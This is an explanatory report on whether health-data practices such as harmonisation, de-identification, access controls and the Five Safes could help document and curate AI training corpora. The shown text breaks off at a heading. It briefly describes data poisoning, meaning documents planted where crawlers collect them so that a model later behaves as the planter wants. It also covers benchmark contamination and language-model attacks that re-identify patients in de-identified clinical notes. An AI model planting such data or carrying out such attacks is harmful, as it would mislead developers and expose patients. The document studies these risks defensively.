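# Health-data pipelines as a model for curating and documenting AI training data

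## Health-data pipelines, AI training corpora and the question of transfer

Health-data platforms bring together patient records from many hospitals and surgeries so that researchers can study them together. The organisations that run these platforms generally decide which sources to admit, then convert the records to a common format, remove identifying details, describe the resulting dataset, and control who may use it and what may leave the platform. Developers of large language models also collect data from many sources, mostly text from the public web. The collection from which a model first learns, called its pretraining corpus, now runs to trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). It is an open question whether the steps used for health data could keep unwanted and unrecorded material out of such corpora, and the answer may differ from step to step.

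The question matters for AI safety because a developer who does not know what a model was trained on can say little about the model with confidence. High test scores mean less if the corpus contained the test questions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of openly documented models, notes that in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for good answers, spurious rewards can work as well as true ones when the training data already contains the test. A developer who does not know what is in the corpus also cannot rule out that someone planted documents in it, or show that hazardous text has been removed.

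*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, raises the possibility of using data as a choke point, for instance by prohibiting or strictly regulating training on certain biological data. Enforcing such a rule requires someone who can check a corpus, and the agenda lists the origin of text already on the internet among the key technical problems. The check is harder once the model exists. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) do not by default link back to the training data, and that major developers keep the origins of that data secret. Any record of the data therefore has to be made before training starts.

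### Following a blood test

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which began in the United States in April 2020, is a working example of the five steps. For example, a hospital laboratory might measure a patient's blood glucose and record the result in the hospital's own system with the patient's name, a date and a local code for the test.

Before the hospital can share that result with researchers through N3C, it must get approval from an ethics board and sign a data transfer agreement with the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), the federal steward of the collection (Suver, Harper and colleagues, 2023, *The N3C governance ecosystem*). *Impact of COVID-19 Diagnosis on Weight Trajectories of Children*, a study that used N3C data, reports that N3C had 98 signed agreements by February 2024.

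The next step is harmonisation, because another hospital may file the same glucose test under a different code or in a different unit. N3C lets each site submit records in any of four data models (agreed sets of tables, fields and codes), and a central pipeline converts them to one common data model, OMOP. *Research informatics and the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the major data models did not readily work together, and that mapping between them took so much staff time that few institutions had wanted to attempt it at full scale. A glossary in *Statistical methods for retrospective harmonization of longitudinal epidemiological data* defines harmonisation as making "putatively equivalent measures" comparable. The word "putatively" matters because somebody has to judge whether two hospitals' glucose tests really measure the same thing.

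N3C de-identifies the resulting data to different degrees and offers several versions. The most detailed version includes true service dates and full postcodes, and researchers need separate ethics approval to use it. A safer version cuts postcodes to three digits and shifts the dates. *More common than we thought*, a study that used this version, describes dates shifted by up to 180 days in either direction, with the intervals within each patient's record preserved. A researcher can see that a patient had a second glucose test nine days after the first, but not the month of either test. Another version contains only aggregate and synthetic data.

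The record comes with a description of the hospital's original data model, the range of the date shift and the date of the last extraction, but N3C replaces the hospital's name with an anonymous identifier. A researcher who notices a strange glucose value therefore cannot trace it to its source, although the steward can.

Access is the last step. The researcher's institution signs a data use agreement, the researcher completes security and ethics training and submits a request, and a committee decides on it. Approved researchers analyze the data in a secure computing system, which British institutions call a trusted research environment, and may not remove the data from it. N3C's system logs what they do. Another committee checks each table of results before publication and by default rejects any result that covers fewer than 20 people. By the December 2025 release, the collection held over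 19.8 million patient records from more than 80 institutions.

### Following a web page

Suppose a nurse writes a blog post explaining blood glucose tests, and a hosting company puts it online. The Olmo 3 models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, but their makers have published the data and code, so we can say fairly exactly what would happen to the post.

The first step would be a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Software extracted the readable text and discarded the page's code. Filters then removed pages that were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. Of 252.6 billion documents, 38.8 billion remained.

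Deduplication cut that to 9.7 billion. The software removed exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across the collection. From each cluster of near-copies, it kept the one with the most recent crawl date. This is a sensible way to keep the text fresh, but it can make provenance harder to trace. If another site reposted the nurse's text a year later, the corpus may hold the repost and lose the original address.

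Classifiers sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. Pages in the lowest bands could drop out, while those in the highest could appear up to seven times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl and the rest mainly from academic PDFs, computer code and mathematics. It drew on 3.15 billion Common Crawl documents, roughly one in eighty of the starting number. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in this mix.

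The process has changed little since. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same order of extraction, cleaning, deduplication and filtering, applied to Common Crawl data up to October 2025. The full corpus contains 20.7 trillion tokens. The developers also use a model to detect content that their policies prohibit. In both pipelines, "quality" means something that software can measure in the text. None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for web pages checks who wrote a page or on what terms its host published it.

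After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on much smaller, more selective datasets to shape how it behaves. The main set of worked examples for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model has about 2.27 million items, compared with billions of documents in the pretraining mix. The prompts come from 16 named sources, with a count for each, and other language models wrote most of the answers. At this scale the team could take steps it did not take for the web data, such as discarding items with non-commercial or unclear licences and running code answers against test cases. But Hohensinner and colleagues warn that when the makers of a "teacher" model, one that writes answers for training another, do not disclose its data, this adds a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

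### Contamination, provenance and identity

Provenance is the record of where an item of data came from, on what terms someone obtained it and what they did to it afterwards. Undocumented content is material whose presence, origin or terms the builders never recorded. It may be harmless, but it becomes a safety problem because contamination can go unnoticed in it.

Contamination is content that should not be in training data, and it comes in three kinds. Leaked test questions come from the benchmarks that developers use to measure models. Planted documents are texts that someone has placed where a crawler or dataset builder will pick them up, so that the model will later behave as that person wants. Hazardous text could help a reader cause serious harm, for example by giving instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A developer can search for leaked questions because the benchmark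 supplies the list, but nobody has a list of planted documents. Hazardous text may be legitimate in a journal or textbook and become a worry only once a model can explain it to anyone.

People often use health data's privacy terms loosely. De-identification is the general term for removing or altering details that point to a person, and the process may be reversible. In pseudonymised data, codes replace names and other direct identifiers, but anyone who holds the key can still identify individuals. Data is anonymised when nobody can identify a person from it by any means reasonably likely to be used.

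The difference matters in UK law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, treats pseudonymised data as personal data, to which data protection law applies in full, and anonymised data as outside that law. In its *Introduction to anonymisation*, now under review after a change in the law in 2025, the ICO discourages using "de-identified" as a synonym for either term because UK data protection law does not define it. The ICO gives the example of a health authority that removes names and addresses from medical records. The approximate dates and places of treatment, the kinds of treatment and the patients' rough ages may still be enough to identify someone. Free text from the web poses the same difficulty, and its identifying details are not sorted into fields that can be deleted.

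### The Five Safes

Many health-data platforms judge their access arrangements by the Five Safes, a framework that splits the decision into five parts. According to the UK Data Service's *what is the five safes framework*, a range of British trusted research environments, including those of Health Data Research UK, adopted it in 2020.

- Safe people: the researchers have the training and the standing to use the data properly.
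- Safe projects: the proposed use is lawful, ethical and sensible, and for National Health Service data, as the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) adds, in the public interest.
- Safe data: the platform has dealt with the risk that the data itself reveals who somebody is.
- Safe settings: the computing system limits unauthorised use and mistakes.
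- Safe outputs: the results that leave the system disclose nothing about individuals.

The framework's originators want all five weighed together, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Guidance on the Five Safes site gives the example of a file released for open public use. Its publisher cannot limit who downloads it or what they do with it, so all the protection must go into the data. In a trusted research environment, the data owner keeps control, so the data can stay more detailed.

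A web corpus that anyone can download is like the public file, because its builders cannot protect anything they failed to remove by monitoring users later. A corpus that a company keeps on its own servers is closer to the trusted research environment, but the company still releases the model, which can sometimes reproduce particular items from its training data. Researchers call this memorisation. Health platforms have begun to face a related problem. The University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* describes an environment whose staff review all results, including the output of AI models, before release to confirm that they identify nobody.

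### The custodian problem

When Suver and colleagues wrote, 75 organisations were contributing records to N3C from over 230 sites. The common objection that web data has no single custodian therefore does not, taken literally, distinguish it from N3C. A custodian is an organisation that holds a dataset, is accountable for it, and can grant, refuse or withdraw access. N3C has one accountable custodian for each source. The hospital agreed to supply the glucose result, can explain what its local code means, and can send a corrected extract if the value is wrong.

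None of this required the patient's agreement. An ethics board at Johns Hopkins University, on which all but three of the contributing institutions relied, waived consent for the contribution of data. The hospital's signature therefore shows that someone is accountable for the record, but not that the patient gave permission.

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) helps locate the difference. It distinguishes the people with rights in a text, the organisation that provides it, the organisation that holds the resulting dataset and the developer who trains a model on it. It calls for binding agreements when data passes from provider to holder and from holder to developer, with each party passing on the restrictions it received. N3C's two contracts, for data transfer and for data use, cover those two handovers.

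In the web pipeline, the first handover involves no signed agreement. Neither the author nor the host of a web page has agreed to supply it for training, describe it or correct it. The host can at most turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file, which well-behaved crawlers obey. Common Crawl and later dataset builders hold copies and can account for what they did to them, but not for what the page originally was or whether the nurse got the reference range right. Jernite and colleagues argue that public dataset repositories do not fill this gap, because they leave uploaders to decide whether the use of a dataset is legal, and uploaders often lack the expertise.

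Some training text has a custodian. For example, part of the corpus for *BLOOM* (2022), a multilingual model, was covered by agreements with the original custodians. How far the health-data steps transfer therefore depends on how much of a corpus can have an accountable source, and on which steps still work for the rest.

Nine cases bear on the question of transfer, four from health data and five from AI training. The OMOP data model tests harmonisation, and the removal of identifiers from clinical notes tests de-identification. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, and Foresight, a generative model trained on England's health records, test control over access and outputs. Among the AI cases, audits of released datasets and legal duties to describe them concern description, while corpora of openly licensed text concern the choice of sources. Leaked, planted and hazardous material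 tests several steps at once, as do proposals for a custodian of AI data.

In each case, it matters both what the step achieved and what it depended on. A filter that needs only the text will work on a blog post as well as on a hospital record. A step that succeeded because a hospital took responsibility for the data can transfer only where someone else is willing to do the same.

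## Harmonising hospital records with the OMOP common data model

N3C converts its hospitals' records to OMOP, the common data model of the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. OMOP has tables organised around the patient, and it sets standard vocabularies for the codes in them. An open international community, Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), maintains the model and publishes free conversion tools. Researchers can write an analysis once and run it on any converted database, so hospitals in different countries can take part in one study without pooling their records.

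### Converting a glucose result

A hospital laboratory might report a blood glucose of 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) under its own code, GLU7. Converting such records starts with a survey of the hospital's database. White Rabbit, one of the OHDSI tools, lists the tables and fields, the common values in each field and how often they occur. *Chapter 6 Extract Transform Load*, by Blacketer and Voss in the OHDSI community's handbook, gives the example of a column for sex in which 1 appears 61,491 times and 2 appears 35,401 times. The data holder has to explain which value means male, because the software can only count them.

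Next, people who know the hospital's database work with people who know OMOP to decide which source column should feed which OMOP field. They usually begin with the patient table, because every clinical record refers to it. Laboratory results go into the Measurement table. The team records these decisions in a specification before anyone writes the conversion program.

Someone with medical knowledge then maps the codes to standard concepts. OMOP's vocabulary tables already do this for widely used coding systems. For example, they link I21, the code for a heart attack in the American version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), to standard concept 312327. GLU7 is the hospital's own code, so it has no such link. A tool called Usagi can suggest one by comparing descriptions. Blacketer and Voss show it matching the Dutch "Hoesten", translated as "Cough", to a standard concept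 for cough with a score of only 0.58 out of 1. A reviewer accepts the suggestion or picks a better concept, and a code with no match gets concept number 0. To map GLU7, the reviewer needs to know what the laboratory measured, such as whether it tested blood plasma or whole blood.

A program then applies the specification and the code mappings to every record. Units need a separate decision. HL7, a health-data standards organisation, states in its *Definitions for the Measurement logical model* that OMOP recommends no particular unit and that converters should map the unit given in the source. A plain conversion would therefore leave a glucose result of 180 mg/dL in those units. A project that wants all its glucose results in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) has to add its own rule. One mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams, and 180 mg/dL is 1.8 grams per litre, which gives 1.8 ÷ 180 = 0.01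 moles per litre, or about 10 mmol/L.

| OMOP field | Contents for this result |
|---|---|
| measurement_concept_id | Standard concept for glucose in blood plasma |
| value_as_number | 10.0 |
| unit_concept_id | Standard concept for mmol/L |
| measurement_source_value | GLU7 |
| value_source_value | 180 |
| unit_source_value | mg/dL |

The last three fields hold the hospital's own code, value and unit, unchanged. An auditor who doubts the 10.0 can redo the arithmetic, and if the hospital later says GLU7 meant something else, the team can correct the mapping and run the conversion again. The rule also has to convert the laboratory's normal range, if it supplied one, because in OMOP the range should be in the same unit as the value.

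### Automated quality checks

After each conversion, the team runs the Data Quality Dashboard, a program that tests the new database. OHDSI describes 20 types of check in version 1, each a template. One template counts the records in which a given field is below a given limit. It finds impossibly old patients when the field is year of birth and the limit is 1850, and prescriptions for a negative number of days when the field is days' supply and the limit is zero. Filling in the templates for the whole model yields 3,351 checks. OHDSI counts 24 types and about 4,000 checks in a later version.

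The checks fall into three groups. Conformance checks test whether the data follows the model's rules. OHDSI's *Chapter 15 Data Quality* gives the example of checking that the doctor named in a prescription record exists in the table of doctors. Completeness checks look for missing data, including codes that ended up as concept 0. Plausibility checks look for things that could hardly be true, such as prostate cancer in a woman or treatment more than 60 days after death. For laboratory values, physicians set the limits at what is biologically implausible, well beyond what is abnormal.

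If the program changed the unit of the glucose result to mmol/L but left the number at 180, a plausibility check should catch the error. But if the reviewer mapped GLU7 to the wrong kind of glucose test, the check would miss it because the converted value, 10.0, would look normal.

A high pass rate therefore needs careful interpretation. *Increasing Trust in Real World Evidence Through Evaluation of Observational Data Quality* (Blacketer, 2021) explains that the hospital can also adjust the threshold at which a check fails. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* reports a 98% pass rate and 100% completeness, but its definition of completeness allows empty fields wherever OMOP does. The dashboard measures how well a database fits OMOP, not how faithfully it reproduces the original records.

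### Written definitions of a disease

A converted database does not yet identify who had a heart attack. Researchers have to write a definition, usually a list of codes with some rules about where and when they must appear, and then label the records that match. They call such a definition a phenotype. The CVD-COVID-UK consortium, which studies COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease, needed definitions that would work on both Welsh and English records, although each country kept its data in its own trusted research environment. Abbasizanjani, Torabi and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonising electronic health records for reproducible research*, describe how the Welsh team prepared its data in four layers:

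1. The raw sources, which researchers can read but not change.
2. Curated tables, cleaned and linked to a list of 3.2 million Welsh residents.
3. Phenotyped tables, which gather the records that match a definition, for example all confirmed or suspected COVID-19 cases among hospital admissions.
4. Project tables, with the same names, columns and categories as their English counterparts.

The consortium aligned about 100 variables with the corresponding variables for more than 56 million people in England. Researchers ran the same analysis in each environment and combined only the results. If a project changed its study period, the team could rebuild only the affected tables.

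Hospitals in both countries code diagnoses in ICD-10, so one code list worked for both. General practice data was harder to harmonise because the Welsh data used an older system, Read V2, and the English data used SNOMED CT. Clinicians helped translate some lists, and the consortium wrote two lists in parallel for new conditions such as COVID-19. One English measure of how many illnesses a patient had relied on the structure of SNOMED CT. The Welsh team could not rebuild it from Read codes, so they used established indexes of illness instead. The variable for burden of illness is therefore defined differently in the two countries, and readers can see this in the code lists and programs that the consortium publishes.

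### What conversion took in Europe

The European Health Data and Evidence Network (EHDEN), a public-private partnership set up in 2018, paid hospitals and other data holders to convert their records to OMOP. The records stay with these "data partners", who run analyses locally and share only aggregate results.

Voss, Blacketer and colleagues (2023), in *European Health Data & Evidence Network*, followed 25 partners in 11 countries that joined during the pandemic. Their abstract reports more than 133 million patients, but their results section reports 67 million, which is close to the sum of the databases they list. The smallest database held 400 patients and the largest 39 million. The researchers surveyed the teams three times, timed each step and collected the dashboard's reports. Most of their results cover the 21 partners that finished the programme with help from EHDEN's specialists.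 The timings therefore describe assisted teams and leave out three partners that had not finished by August 2022.

The median conversion took 358 days, with a range of 172 to 622. Eleven of the 21 partners met the contract's 365-day limit, ten took part in an international study of complications after COVID-19, and eight did both, which was the researchers' test of success. Mapping codes and checking quality took the longest. Eleven teams named code mapping as one of the hardest steps, and the typical partner had seven source vocabularies. The teams ran the dashboard a median of three times. Early runs mostly found violations of OMOP's technical rules, and later runs found subtler problems with local codes.

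Five of the eight successful partners had started work immediately, compared with four of the other 13. With so few partners, this is weak evidence about causes, and the notes from project meetings are more informative. One partner waited over six months for ethics approval. Another took 364 days to design the conversion, because the main developer lacked the necessary access rights and often had to wait for the person who knew the data best. A team of only physicians made little progress until a technical expert joined. These delays came from getting permission and getting the right people talking to each other, and had almost nothing to do with the data model itself.

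As a side benefit, 13 of the 21 teams reported learning something about their own data. But only four had firm plans to keep improving the converted version for research. A common data model needs upkeep because both the hospital's codes and the standard vocabularies change.

EHDEN's public catalogue had nevertheless grown to 210 data sources from 30 countries by September 2024, with a median of about 458,000 people per source. Three quarters of the sources used electronic health records. EHDEN had also certified 64 small and medium-sized companies to help with conversions. It paid partners 30% of their grant for a written specification, before they had converted any data. It paid another 40% for a working conversion and the last 30% after a final inspection.

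### What conversion loses

*Transforming and evaluating electronic health record disease phenotyping algorithms* gives unusually detailed figures for British data. The project converted about 1.1 billion rows of general practice, hospital and death records. It mapped 97.4% of the events coded in Read and 99.1% of those coded in ICD-10. For drugs, it mapped only 62.5% of the codes in use, but these accounted for 92.7% of the events. Laboratory results had the lowest mapping rate, at 54.1% of about 125.6 million results.

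Abbasizanjani and colleagues point out that some laboratory datasets have no data dictionary, which can leave a glucose result unmapped. An unmapped result can stay in the database with its original code, but an analysis that searches for the standard concept will miss it.

Conversion can also drop whole patient records. *A Semantic Transformation Methodology for the Secondary Use of Observational Healthcare Data* reports that 855,101 of 893,870 patients reached the OMOP version, a loss of about 4%. The conversion deliberately left out patients with no date of birth, because OMOP requires a year of birth. Among patients with heart attacks, the loss was only six in 2,562, so an average loss is a poor guide to the loss in a particular study.

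Free text is harder to map. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data* (Declerck, Deschepper and colleagues, June 2026) compared Ghent University Hospital's mappings with a reference dictionary from a network of Belgian hospitals. Agreement was high for structured variables. But the team left out smoking status, a serious gap in a lung cancer dataset, because the hospital recorded it as free text and OMOP had no suitable concepts for it. The team also could not fully replicate the reference mapping, because the dictionary gave the target concept for each variable but not the original source, the extraction method or the reason for the choice.

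Software can do some of the mapping. *Kineret*, an account of Israel's largest hospital network, reports that a language-based model mapped about 85% of terms with an accuracy above 0.9. Specialists mapped the rest, with laboratory staff working on laboratory terms. Today's language models could probably map more, but they still couldn't interpret a column of 1s and 2s, or a code such as GLU7, if nothing in the database explained it.

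### From hospital records to web pages

OMOP works because hospitals record the same kinds of facts and because someone at the source can explain a local code. A nurse's blog post about glucose tests has neither advantage. It might contain a reference range, a story about a patient and a recipe, and there is no agreed set of tables for that mixture. Even if there were, reducing the post to fields would discard the prose that a language model is meant to learn from.

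A common schema could more easily hold the post's metadata, because every page in a corpus has an address, a capture date, a language, terms of use (stated or not) and a processing history. The crawler records the address and date, software can estimate the language, and the corpus builder knows what its own filters did. The builder can therefore fill in most of these fields without asking whoever wrote the page.

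The licence is the exception, and it poses much the same problem as GLU7. One page may say "CC BY", another "Creative Commons Attribution 4.0" and a third "free to share with credit". SPDX, a public list of licence identifiers, provides a standard vocabulary, but it has a separate entry for each version of a Creative Commons licence, so "CC BY" without a version number has no exact match. In a hospital the mapper would ask the data holder, but a web host has made no commitment to answer and may not know whether the nurse copied part of the post from somewhere else.

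Corpus builders could adopt several practices from health data without help from the host. They could store a page's original licence wording alongside the standard licence code, as OMOP keeps the hospital's code beside its own. They could also keep the raw crawl as a read-only layer and link each training document back to it.

*Transforming Estonian health data* reports that the same diagnosis appeared in health records, insurance claims and prescriptions, often with no way to tell whether these referred to a single event. The project kept every copy and recorded where each came from. A corpus builder has good reasons to delete repeated text, but could still keep a list of the web addresses where it appeared. The Olmo 3 pipeline, which favours the latest copy, would then lose less information about provenance.

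Mapping rules can have provenance as well. Carrot, the software described in *Conversion of Sensitive Data* (2025), lets OMOP experts write rules from a description of a dataset without seeing any patient's record. It marks each rule as written by hand, reused from an earlier project or derived from the standard vocabularies. Its developers have produced over 45,000 rules and converted more than five million patient records. They also warn that once data from many organisations looks alike, users may forget the underlying differences. Users of a training corpus could make the same mistake with a licence column if some entries came from a publisher and others were predicted by a classifier.

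The nearest thing to a common standard for AI datasets is Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. It builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file is a short machine-readable document that accompanies a dataset and gives its name, creator, licence and publication date. It also lists the dataset's files, with checksums for detecting changes, and describes the fields in each record. An extension covers how people collected, labelled and processed the data. Large dataset repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle support the format, so a program can find and load datasets from different repositories in the same way.

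Croissant requires less of a dataset than OMOP does. It describes the data without changing it, so it is closer to White Rabbit's survey of a database than to the finished conversion. Two datasets with valid Croissant files may still use different columns and different words for the same thing. Allowing these differences is reasonable for a format that has to cover images, audio and tables as well as text, and it helps explain why adoption has been easy.

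A single licence entry for a web corpus can state the terms on which the builder releases the collection, but it gives little information about the billions of pages inside. Croissant can describe a column that gives the source and licence of each document, if somebody has filled one in. When a repository generates the Croissant file automatically, software can read the column names from the data, but the licence is whatever the uploader entered. EHDEN paid for its specifications and had people inspect them, whereas uploaders to a public repository usually get neither funding nor inspection.

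With per-document metadata, a builder could run something like the Data Quality Dashboard on a corpus. Conformance checks would find licence codes that are not on the standard list. Completeness checks would give the share of documents with no known source, which would be useful to publish. Plausibility checks would catch a page whose capture date is earlier than its publication date. These checks would take little compute because they need only the metadata and a set of rules.

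None of these checks would expose a planted document, which can have a real address, a valid licence and a sensible date. The metadata would be more useful after someone had found one. A developer who learned that a website was hosting planted text could list every document taken from it, see which training mixes included them and remove them from the next mix. Without an address for each document, the developer would have to search for the text and would find only copies that resembled the known one.

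## Removing personal identifiers from clinical notes and from web text

An OMOP database keeps a hospital's original entries beside the converted ones, which helps auditors but can expose patients. Posada, Flowers and Desai, in *Considerations for De-identification of the OMOP Common Data Model*, warn that the original entries may contain free text with identifying details. The simplest fix they describe is to delete every entry that has no standard code. This loses some provenance information but leaves most of the database usable. The same fix doesn't work for a doctor's note, which is entirely free text.

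The Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC) is a widely used database that includes such notes. They are discharge summaries, which recount a hospital stay, and radiologists' reports. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, builds MIMIC with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and PhysioNet, an online repository for medical research data, distributes it. *Platelet trajectory patterns and 28-day mortality in ICU stroke patients*, which used version 3.1, reports that it covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2022.

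### Two legal routes

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, no longer restricts a record once a hospital has de-identified it. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the rule, describes two ways to meet the rule's de-identification standard in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique number or code. The hospital must remove every part of a date except the year and change ages over 89 to "90 or older". It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge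 that the remaining information could identify someone.

Expert determination relies on the judgment of a person with the right statistical training instead of a fixed list of identifiers to remove. The expert analyses the data, concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the reasons. The expert has to consider who will receive the data and what else they could look up, so the same notes might be acceptable in a locked-down system but not on a public website. HHS acknowledges that data de-identified by either method still carries some risk of identification.

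### How MIMIC removes names and dates

MIMIC follows Safe Harbor. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes running two programs over clinical notes to find identifiers. One uses rules, which can look for words after "Mrs" or "Dr", digits arranged like a date, and entries on lists of names. The other is a neural network that learned to recognise identifiers from their context. Three underscores replace anything either program flags. For example, an invented line from a discharge summary, "Mrs Alvarez, whom Dr Chen saw on 3 March, takes metformin," becomes "Mrs ___, whom Dr ___ saw on ___, takes metformin."

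Removing text that either program flags catches more identifiers, but it can also delete words that identify no one, such as the name in "Parkinson's disease". The team also reviewed the results by hand. It dropped two sections of the discharge summaries, Social History and Discharge Instructions, because they carried a higher risk of re-identification and, in its view, had no bearing on medical care. Doctors often record smoking and drinking under Social History, so this cut removes information that some researchers need.

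When identifiers are replaced with underscores, a name that both programs miss stands out as the only real name among the blanks. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) presents a newer de-identification tool that replaces identifiers with invented ones, so a reader cannot easily tell a missed name from a fake one.

MIMIC shifts all of a patient's dates in its tables by one random amount, much as N3C does, which preserves the intervals between them. Shifting each date separately might make a patient seem to go home before an operation. If every patient's dates shifted by the same amount, anyone who worked out one real date could recover all the others in the database.

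When each patient's dates are shifted by a different amount, one known date exposes only that patient's timeline. *TIDE 2.0* therefore limits its claim for date-shifting to cases where the reader knows of no outside event, such as a road accident in the local news, that would date the record. MIMIC's shifts are large. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a patient's record is set in 2150, with a note that the true year was between 2011 and 2013 so that researchers can allow for changes in medical practice.

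### Measuring what the tools miss

To test a de-identification tool, researchers need a gold standard, which is a set of notes in which every identifier is already marked. Recall is the share of those identifiers that the tool finds. Precision is the share of the tool's deletions that were identifiers. Hospitals usually care more about recall, because a missed identifier could reveal who a patient is, while a wrong deletion removes a few words.

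*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compares several tools on notes from MIMIC. One test set had 889 identifiers in 1,307 short nursing notes, and the other had 29,023 in 494 discharge summaries. Burkin's own tool uses Gemma 4, an open language model that runs on a single graphics card. Running the model locally matters because data use agreements often forbid sending notes to an outside company's model.

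| Tool | Recall, nursing notes | Precision, nursing notes | Recall, discharge summaries | Precision, discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and name lists) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Philter (rule-based) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained clinical model) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Burkin's tool: language model and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
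| Burkin's tool: the same plus a clinical model | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

The language model is useful, but it doesn't make the older tools obsolete. On the nursing notes, deid, first published in 2008, came close to the best result, helped by lists its developers made specifically for those notes. Philter had the highest recall on the discharge summaries. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

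These figures probably overstate every tool's performance somewhat. Burkin counts an identifier as found if the tool deletes any part of it, so removing "Maria" from "Maria Alvarez" would count. Philter deleted at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries, but only 83.3% of their characters. The identifiers are also realistic fakes. For the discharge summaries, Burkin's software filled MIMIC's underscores with invented details, so the test cannot show whether a tool would catch identifiers that MIMIC's own programs missed. This method partly explains the clinical model's 73.8%. The model found over 99% of the identifiers whose type the software could infer, but only 41% of the names inserted where the type was unclear. Burkin also tuned the new tool on other notes from the same hospital, but did not tune the tools it was compared with.

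A de-identification tool can do much worse on another hospital's notes. Posada and colleagues cite a study in which the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.95 to 0.86 when a model was used at a different institution. Burkin therefore advises each site to measure recall on a sample of its own notes. A hospital can do this because it has the original text and staff who can read it.

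### Why 99% recall is not enough

If a clinical note contains 10 identifiers and a tool catches each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The other 9.6% of notes would keep at least one identifier, or about 28,700 notes in a collection of 300,000 such notes.

Longer notes are more likely to have an identifier left in them. Burkin's discharge summaries averaged about 59 identifiers each, and at that length the same tool would miss at least one in about 45% of notes. Misses tend to cluster, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will often miss it every time it appears. That would leave fewer notes with leaks but more leaks in each. A leftover identifier may also be harmless, such as the name of a ward, but nobody knows in advance which notes contain the harmful ones, and rereading 300,000 notes by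 hand would defeat the purpose of using software.

Health platforms therefore add contracts and access controls. Before using MIMIC, researchers must complete a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement to keep the data secure, not share it, not try to identify anyone, and report any problems with the de-identification. Approved users can process the notes on their own machines, as Burkin did. MIMIC has no trusted research environment to stop a careless user, so PhysioNet relies on knowing who has the data and what they agreed to. When users report a missed name, the database's maintainers can correct the next version.

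### Identifying patients without their names

Combinations of ordinary facts can re-identify people in coded records such as UK Biobank's, even when no names remain, and clinical notes contain many more such facts. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model could infer from the facts left in de-identified notes. They took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, de-identified the notes with Philter, and trained a small language model to predict the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the local income was above or below the median, and the year and month of the note.

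For notes the model had not seen, the researchers matched its predictions against a list of patients and picked one match at random. With their best setting, they picked the right patient 0.34% of the time. An attacker who always guessed the most common value for each attribute would have succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the model raised the risk about 37-fold. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a 0.34% risk would expose about 170 patients in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV.

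They also measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 82.8 with the original notes and 78.4 with the de-identified ones, so de-identification had removed little of the information about where patients lived. Some of the 78.4 may reflect identifiers that Philter failed to remove, but the model scored 58.6 with the diagnosis alone, which suggests that medical content by itself reveals a little about where a patient lives.

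The experiment gave the attacker a complete list of the hospital's patients and a large set of its notes with the right answers attached. These were big advantages, and an outsider would rarely have either. The attack was weak in other respects. The model had only 110 million parameters, and a current AI agent that could search the web might narrow the matches much further.

The researchers' claim that the same rate would expose over 800,000 urban Americans is less convincing. Their six attributes allow only 5,760 combinations, so in a larger population far more people share each combination, and picking one of them at random identifies the right person less often.

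Researchers are also using such attacks as safety checks. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) proposes using re-identification models to find risky documents before release, and reports experiments on Wikipedia, European court rulings and synthetic clinical notes. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a simulated attacker that lists possible patients for each document, with a statistical guarantee on how often the list includes the right one. If the list has only three names, the hospital can redact more or withhold the document. This resembles an automated expert determination, and its reliability depends on how well the simulated attacker imitates a real one.

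Jiang and colleagues recommend matching access controls to the risk of re-identification, and taking the same precautions with models trained on de-identified notes, because models can memorise their training data. This concern applies equally to Foresight, a model trained on England's health records.

### What web corpora remove

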